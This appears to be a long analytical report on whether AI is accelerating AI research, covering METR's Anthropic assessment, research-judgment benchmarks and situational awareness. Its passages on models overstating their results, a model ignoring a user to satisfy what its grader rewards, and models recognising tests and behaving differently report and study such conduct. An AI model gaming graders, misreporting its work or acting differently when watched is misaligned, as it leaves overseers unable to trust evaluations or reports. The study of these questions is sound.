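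All these methods rely on some outside source of truth. Veritas needed official verdicts to show that its tests were valid, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine needs examples with known answers. Iacob and colleagues point out that these examples keep the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what the known answers can measure. Planted flaws supply such answers, but there may be none for judging the overall safety of a new system.

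New validators could therefore make the safety premise false for some capabilities while it remains true for others. For each capability, this depends on whether anyone has found a trustworthy anchor for it and whether optimizing for the scores already in use strengthens or weakens it.

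## Research speed on well-specified tasks

Research speed is the pace at which a system completes well-specified research tasks. It has the most trustworthy reference points of the five capabilities, because timing a system against a fixed target resolves most disagreements about it. But a company that says AI has doubled its research speed may mean that its researchers finish a given task in half the time, that they produce twice as much value in a month, or that its next model is improving at twice the old rate.

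The speedup on a task can differ widely from the speedup in research output or model improvement. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and an agent makes the coding ten times faster. A week's work now takes 55% of a week, so the researcher gets through 1.8 times as much. Whether the extra output is worth as much as the old depends on how the researcher uses the time saved. The next model improves faster only if the company has the computing power to test the additional ideas and some of them work.

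### Finishing sooner and producing more of value

The cleanest measurement of task speed comes from a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot tested only one task, which can be scored by timing the script, and had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

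Most other evidence is self-reported. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR also asked three questions about value, such as how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to these questions were between 1.4 and 2.

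METR attributes the gap to people taking on tasks that AI has made quick. For example, a researcher can now have an agent build an interactive dashboard for a dataset. The agent does this far faster than the researcher could by hand, but the researcher would never have built the dashboard by hand because it hardly matters to the project.

Even the value figures may be too high. In METR's early 2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven respondents put their gain at ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

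Companies can measure productivity by counting code instead of asking people. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled, under standard economic models and assuming a line of code is as good as it used to be. Others at METR disagree.

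If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of useful code, eight times as much useful code doubles output. But if half of the new lines are padding, which a line count can't reveal, the amount of useful code has grown only fourfold and output by a factor of 1.6.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR made the most thorough attempt to measure how fast the models themselves improve, working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those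 models.

Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models for the trend line. Under other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

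When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. At that rate, a year's worth of the old progress takes about eight and a half months, compared with a little over six at 1.9. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

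A single unusually good model can also make the trend look faster than it is. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Anthropic appeared to have made half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. Progress might have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone allow this reading, but points out that the unreleased ones rule it out and raise the estimated acceleration from a factor of about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well, which would make the lasting acceleration real but smaller than 1.9.

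METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration came mostly from people doing research with AI's help.

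Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise makes it less likely that they read the data wishfully, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. This also matters for policy because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had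 already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast because of AI, its researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) derives this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training algorithms. The growth rates of a product add up, so if compute grows at rate c and algorithmic efficiency at rate a, their product grows at c + a. To double that rate while c stays the same, algorithmic efficiency must grow at c + 2a, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. This factor is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to growth, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3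 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

The other step concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of progress grows with the square root of each. With compute unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises that estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

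In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 12 times, which Cotra notes is close to ten. This agreement is weak support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and its survey suggests that people's estimates of their speedup are well above the value they add. The tenfold figure also refers to serial labour acceleration, a stricter measure than how much faster a task gets done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration to mean that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could think, code and hold meetings at four times normal speed. According to the article, even a fourfold acceleration was very unlikely with the AI that Anthropic had then.

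The derivation is also sensitive to its weights. If labour had a weight of three quarters instead of one half, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take 4.3 times as much labour. With a weight of one third, it would take 27 times as much.

If AI doubles researchers' effective labour, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, then under the same model, with equal weights throughout, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and AI capabilities 1.2 times as fast. For capability progress to have truly doubled in speed, researchers at Anthropic must therefore have gained far more than most technical workers report, unless other factors contributed substantially or the index overstates the progress.

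### Which tasks OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 break down success rates by task length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded less often on the longer tasks, but both rates rose by almost the same number of percentage points.

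Success rates differ more by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference and serving code. Inference code is among the easiest work to check, so ease of checking alone does not explain the differences.

One likely reason is that the starting point changes. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed the following April. This test also measures speed, but every model starts from the same slow program. An agent assigned to a company's real inference code starts with code that skilled engineers have already optimized, so the easy gains are gone.

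The check may also be harder than it looks. Testing one function on one processor takes seconds, but serving software runs on many machines under changing demand, and some faults appear only there. A change can pass every quick test and still slow the whole system down. The quick tests then cover only part of the task, and the rest needs a slow trial or an experienced engineer.

The 79% success rate for monitoring, by contrast, may overstate how well agents detect faults. If nine out of ten checks are on healthy runs, an agent that always reports no fault will be right 90% of the time. A missed fault may also never be recorded as a failure, especially since OpenAI's method in September counted only tasks whose outcome its classifier could establish. The success rate would be more informative alongside the share of real faults that agents caught.

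According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude was completing 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks by May 2026, up from 26% half a year earlier. The two companies' task sets differ too much for a direct comparison, but Claude improved faster than one would expect if agents got better only where someone had written a precise test. Even a vague request for code ends in a program that runs or breaks, so training on well-specified programming may also have improved Claude's work on less-specified tasks.

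Success rates at a single date are a poor test of the argument about validators. A check that is easy to run lets a loop improve faster, but agents' current performance also depends on task length, training data and the standard people had already reached. A better test would follow each type of work for a year or more and compare the gains.

### An index made of cheap tests

The AECI combines benchmarks, and people mostly build benchmarks for skills that are easy to score. A loop that improved only those skills would raise the index even if all other skills stayed the same. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version of the index has more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. On this objection, the 1.9 measures progress on the skills that the loop improves most.

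METR's estimate is explicitly about well-specified tasks, so the objection doesn't undermine it as a measure of research speed. The objection applies when someone reads the estimate as the speed of AI progress in general. Even then, a benchmark can exaggerate the level of a capability without distorting its acceleration. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject about half of the software repairs by recent agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would also have rejected half of the passing repairs by earlier agents, the number of acceptable repairs has grown in proportion to the score.

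The AECI's acceleration would not match that of wider capability if the relation between the two changed. Suppose wider capability used to rise by 0.5 for every point on the AECI. If it still does, it has also accelerated 1.9-fold. If it now rises by only 0.3 per point, because loops do more of the work and select more strongly for the scores, it has accelerated only 1.14-fold. The argument about validators implies that the rise per point would fall in this way, but the AECI alone cannot show whether it has.

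A benchmark is saturated once a model answers nearly every question correctly, after which further improvement hardly changes the score. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. Their update to METR's own tests adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment, and that models had not designed any evaluations that METR's staff found useful.

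METR's judgment also rested on evidence other than benchmarks, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted. Some evidence of this kind from OpenAI is public. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped holding sessions, and fewer people now ask for help in one of the main internal support channels. Benchmark tuning could not easily produce these changes, so they are a sign that the models are useful, though the problems involved are still technical faults with a clear remedy.

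Speed on well-specified tasks can help less specified research indirectly. Brinsa cites an Anthropic researcher's account of colleagues who used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea took a day or two, and who now try far more ideas with AI. A scientist whose judgment hasn't improved may therefore make more discoveries. But this benefit is limited. If choosing and interpreting experiments takes 20% of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the researcher becomes only five times as productive. For this reason, OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

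### Counting discoveries

Counts of discoveries measure research results without relying on a company's own benchmarks. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public time series in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records can begin before the models existed, which gives a baseline, and they count finished results instead of hours or lines of code.

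A simple count also has weaknesses. It gives a minor software flaw the same weight as a serious one, and it can rise just because more people are searching. It also misses the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, which may matter most to the next model. In another note, METR sought to separate human work from AI work by classifying contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

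Results in all of these fields can also be checked reliably. A proof checker can verify a theorem, an exploit either opens the system or fails, and a clock can time an algorithm. If progress in these fields accelerated, that would be good evidence that AI speeds up well-specified research outside the companies' own tests, but little evidence about fields where experts must argue over whether a result is a discovery.

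## Research judgment: choosing experiments and choosing problems

Companies usually give new staff narrow assignments and let senior people choose them. Anthropic describes a progression from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. Research judgment has similar levels. A scientist may choose experiments for a problem someone else has set, invent a new method, or decide which problems are worth working on.

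These kinds of judgment differ in how soon and how clearly anyone can score them. Suppose a team is choosing web pages to train a small language model on. If a researcher proposes dropping the shortest pages, the team can check within hours, using a single training run, whether the loss falls. A new way of ranking pages may take weeks to develop, and the team must also compare it with existing methods and check that the gain holds for other models. If the team's leader decides to spend the year on training data instead of a new network design, no test will settle whether that was right, because nobody sees what a year of work on the design would have produced.

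### Experiments for a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experiment choice separately from coding skill. It has eight tasks drawn from AI research, including curating training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The tasks are secret so that future models cannot learn the answers in training, but Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for an unused one. The task is to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score is its average loss across the languages. The pool holds 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, yet the two languages count equally. Giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text between four and five times, and a researcher has to find out whether that much repetition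 helps.

The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

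Jaffe and Sherburn express skill as a compute multiplier, the factor by which good choices increase what a fixed amount of computing can achieve. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a final score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes below the expert, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 2.

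The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Results vary so much between tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure. The multipliers also depend on which experts set the baseline. Each task had about three, and a larger panel would probably have set a higher baseline. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, about one-thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

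Final scores show no such acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also rescaled each model's final result so that a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1, regardless of how much computing the model used. By this measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in December 2025. Both trends can hold because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Suppose a run's score rises by 0.1 each time its computing doubles. A model with a multiplier of 4 would reach the expert's score after 10 hours, but by the end of its 40 hours it would be only 0.2 ahead. The fast trend is therefore useful to a company that wants known results with less computing, but it is weaker evidence about whether models will reach results that experts could not.

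The transcripts also show a weakness in interpreting results. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Its multiplier of 1.68 was still above the expert baseline, though the interval (0.76 to 3.81) includes 1. Skipping repeat runs does limited damage here because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify. Scoring has little noise and usually takes less than ten minutes, so a mistaken conclusion can soon be caught by running another experiment. A team whose experiments each take a month could not catch mistakes that quickly.

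### Inventing a method

A model can beat the expert baseline without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5, with access to the web, to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some submissions tuned a known recipe, others combined published components, and a few changed the structure of a component. None introduced a new component. The researchers also checked about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful tenth of runs and found no inventions.

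The human experts did not invent anything in these tasks either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published components, 20% tuned known recipes and 8% modified a component. With 40 hours of computing and a score that rises with every small gain, an expert has little reason to risk trying a new idea. The tasks therefore explain the absence of inventions better than any difference between models and people does.

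Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 try to find a training technique better than Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong, recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

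GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% once Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method achieved 2% (Owen, 2026), which is effectively no improvement. Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were, so a researcher would have had to check everything.

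Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. These models did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Knowing the idea was not enough, so a lack of ideas cannot fully explain why the earlier models failed. Their scores also reflect how well they implemented an idea and how long they persisted with it.

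The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch chose a human technique already known to work, while many researchers given 3,000 hours of computing would presumably have found nothing worth publishing. Giving the same assignment to several human teams would show how often people succeed. Simon Willison recorded on his weblog that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that reduced its usefulness for frontier AI research, and later retreated from that policy. If the safeguards were active in Epoch's runs, Fable 5's 2% result understates what the model could do.

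### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of the decisions to the agent. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data it is not suited to. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of graphics processors to produce a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

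The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the tabular-data paper 1, both clear rejections. The agent repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, so engineering was not the problem. The researchers found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agent's judgment failed once those hypotheses ran into problems. In the personas run, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the tabular-data run, it considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests that relied on artificial changes to the data. It still had 110 hours left, but it didn't try anything fundamentally different. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both runs finished with more than half of the model-use budget unspent.

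A second AI agent reviewed each of the first agent's drafts, seeing only the finished document, and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later judged most serious, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The first agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It could improve a paper by addressing individual comments, but did not recognise which comments meant it should start again.

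Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors had also spent months on their papers and used far more computing. Some members of the core team publicly doubt that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have published the reviews. They also repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent harness, and most of the same failures recurred. One failure took a different form. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left to develop the best one.

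Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agent to get stuck in technical errors it could not resolve, but it did not. The median collaborator gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither paper did. The collaborators, who work on AI research and evaluation, had underestimated the agent's engineering but not its research.

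### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

Choosing a problem means judging an idea before there are any results. At a minimum, this requires noticing when a proposed experiment cannot answer the question it is meant to answer. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench*, using 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They removed the results and asked twelve models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis, using the conference reviewers' soundness scores as the reference answers.

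On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had rated unsound. When Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, that share fell to 20%, but the share of sound proposals they approved also fell, from 92% to 36%. With sound and unsound proposals weighted equally, the models' accuracy was 59% under the ordinary instructions and 58% under the strict ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The strict instructions made the models approve fewer proposals but, on average, did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

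The reviewers had an advantage over the models because the reviewers had read the full papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same information the models received. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The study tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than those in the other experiments, so the newest models may do better.

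A sound proposal may still not be worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to measuring problem choice by asking which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement reached 68% for the revised judgments they were strongly confident in.

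To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Because there are so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly better than guessing.

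Part of Fable 5's shortfall comes from a specific mistake. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more fully, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. This mistake may be much easier to correct than a general inability to recognise good research.

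The correct answer in TASTE is also just the one experienced researchers prefer, since nobody carried out the proposals. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases where experts disagree, which may include many of the choices that matter most to a research programme.

### Slow progress or hidden progress

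The studies test different decisions against different standards, so their results do not fit on one scale.

| Study | Decision tested | Source of the verdict | Best result | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiment to run next | Automatic score, usually within ten minutes | 2.3 times the expert's compute efficiency | Best of at least two experts, with equal computing |
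| Owen and Bye | What new technique to develop | Measured gain, with human inspection | 15% of the gain, for models that had not seen the answer | One successful human technique |
| Kirgis and colleagues | How to answer an open question | Authors who had worked on it for months | 2 out of 6 | Papers worthy of a leading conference |
| Ho and colleagues | Whether a plan is sound | Conference reviewers | 65% of unsound and 75% of sound plans identified | Reviewers' scores |
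| Baig and colleagues | Which of two proposals is better | Preferences of safety researchers | 60% | 77% estimated human agreement |

Models do best where their work can be scored quickly and automatically, which fits the view that judgment lags because loops cannot score it. Differences between models do not explain the pattern, since it also appears within a single model. Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers earned 2 and 1 out of 6, has a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, not far below the best human attempts. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the experts on four TasteVal tasks but was close to chance in TASTE. However, the evaluations differ in their standard of comparison as well as in how easily they can be scored. TasteVal compares a model with one expert who has the same computing resources, whereas Kirgis and colleagues compare it with the results of a team's work over months.

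Jaffe and Sherburn changed only the scoring in four tasks, so that the model did not know the scoring formula and received no scores while it worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. If these drops are real, each model lost at least half its efficiency, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt the harder versions, so comparing the models with them is also unfair to the models.

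The same experiment is evidence that skill can also grow where no score is available. Opus 5 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about 9.5 times as efficient without it, so removing the score did not shrink its lead. This may be partly because Opus 5 was better at building a substitute for the score. Both models made their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden test. This method works only when there is a definite hidden score to guess at, which a team deciding what to study next year does not have.

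Progress may also be larger than it looks because people notice research only when it is good enough to use. Suppose the quality of a model's papers follows a bell curve and each generation raises the average by one standard deviation. If the first generation's average is three standard deviations below the bar for acceptance, about 0.1% of its papers pass. The share then rises to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84% over the next four generations. Someone who read ten papers from each generation would probably find no acceptable papers in the first two and about eight in the fifth, even though average quality rose by the same amount each time.

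Finer measures do show some progress of this kind. For one, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended investigation. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, shown how the session turned out, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview, from April 2026. These figures do not show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice left room for improvement. A Claude judge may also favour Claude's proposals. The rise between models is better evidence of progress, since both problems affected both models' results.

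Jaffe and Sherburn found steady but slow progress in another component of judgment, predicting how an experiment will turn out. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, and measured the errors relative to the usual change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, while random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of that gap, with the error falling by around 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it in October 2030. A model that predicts well can skip experiments with obvious outcomes, so this skill should directly improve its choice of experiments.

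There is little sign of hidden growth in problem choice so far. The models in TASTE came out between October 2025 and the summer of 2026, while the TasteVal multiplier doubled more than once, yet nearly all of them scored within the margin of error around chance. A test of 92 pairs is too small to reliably detect a gain of five percentage points, so TASTE rules out a large improvement across all models but not a small one. On this evidence, hidden progress is a good explanation for part of what has happened in experiment choice, but problem choice does seem to lag.

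Both explanations may be true, since poor scoring can slow progress while a high bar hides whatever progress there is. Repeating the experiment on unpublished questions would help separate them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, and the six-point grades could show improvement well before any paper passes. If the grades rise from 1 and 2 to 3, acceptable papers may follow soon. If they stay the same while engineering continues to improve, the case for hidden progress will be much weaker.

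### Training for judgment, and doing without it

Judgment could improve faster if companies found a way to reward it. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet train directly for skill at choosing experiments, in which case the recent progress is a by-product gain. The AI reviewers in the study of unpublished questions consistently rejected weak papers, but this doesn't show that they could serve as a validator. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. GPT-5.4 did reject all 1,099 proposals under the strict instructions in SoundnessBench, including the 641 that reviewers considered sound.

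Human reviewers would be a slow and noisy source of reward. NeurIPS has twice had separate committees review the same papers, and the results imply that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. Researchers' preferences are quicker to collect, but TASTE shows that they become reasonably consistent only after discussion and heavy filtering. Training on them would also pass the researchers' blind spots on to the model.

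Anthropic still sees a large gap in Claude's ability to choose goals, but argues that this need not prevent rapid progress. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and agents already do this kind of work well. Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

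Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick gains on problems with a clear measure, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that these gains will add up to broad self-improvement. The disagreement is about how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before fits Anthropic's argument, but people were still choosing the problems during that acceleration, so it is not evidence about a loop that chooses its own problems.

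The two rejected papers suggest how such a loop might go wrong. In both runs the agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it too weakly, and switched to one that was easier to support. David Africa, one of the authors who graded the work, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A loop that chose its research programme this way would drift towards questions that small, quick experiments can answer, even if no one had told it to prefer them.

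## Situational awareness and whether it grows without being scored

A model that does research for an AI company comes across evidence about its own training, the tools around it and the tests it has to pass. It may use that evidence to develop situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on. A team that wants faster code or better experiments has little reason to score this capability, so any improvement would probably be a by-product. That would be awkward, because companies judge a model's safety partly by its behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

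### Awareness, knowledge and motive

A model shows situational awareness when it applies what it knows to its own position, for example by noticing that its commands reach a customer's live database and making a backup before it deletes anything. Explaining what a benchmark is takes only general knowledge. Evaluation awareness is narrower than situational awareness and concerns only whether someone is testing the model. A model might show it by concluding that a customer's story is invented because every detail leads to the same moral dilemma.

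Reward-seeking is a disposition rather than a kind of knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request show that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user.

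Reward-seeking requires some situational awareness, because a model cannot aim for a high score from a grader it does not represent in any way. A model with that awareness may still do what the user asked rather than seek reward.

### How awareness could grow as a by-product

The simplest way situational awareness could grow is through broader knowledge. Training text describes how companies train models, which benchmarks they use and what earlier tests looked like. A model that learns this text better should know more about its own likely situation, even if nobody rewards it for knowing. This explanation would be doubtful if larger models, which absorb more of the text, were no better at telling tests from real use, or if a model trained on text with no discussion of AI evaluation recognised tests just as often.

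Agent tasks could have a similar effect. An agent that repairs software has to work out which files it may edit, whether a command failed because of a bug or a missing permission, and how much of its budget remains. Practice at inferring such facts might also help it infer whether the customer is real. If so, training on long agent tasks should increase situational awareness more than the same amount of training on short questions. Finding no difference would be evidence against this hypothesis, as would finding that agents still misread their surroundings as they become more capable.

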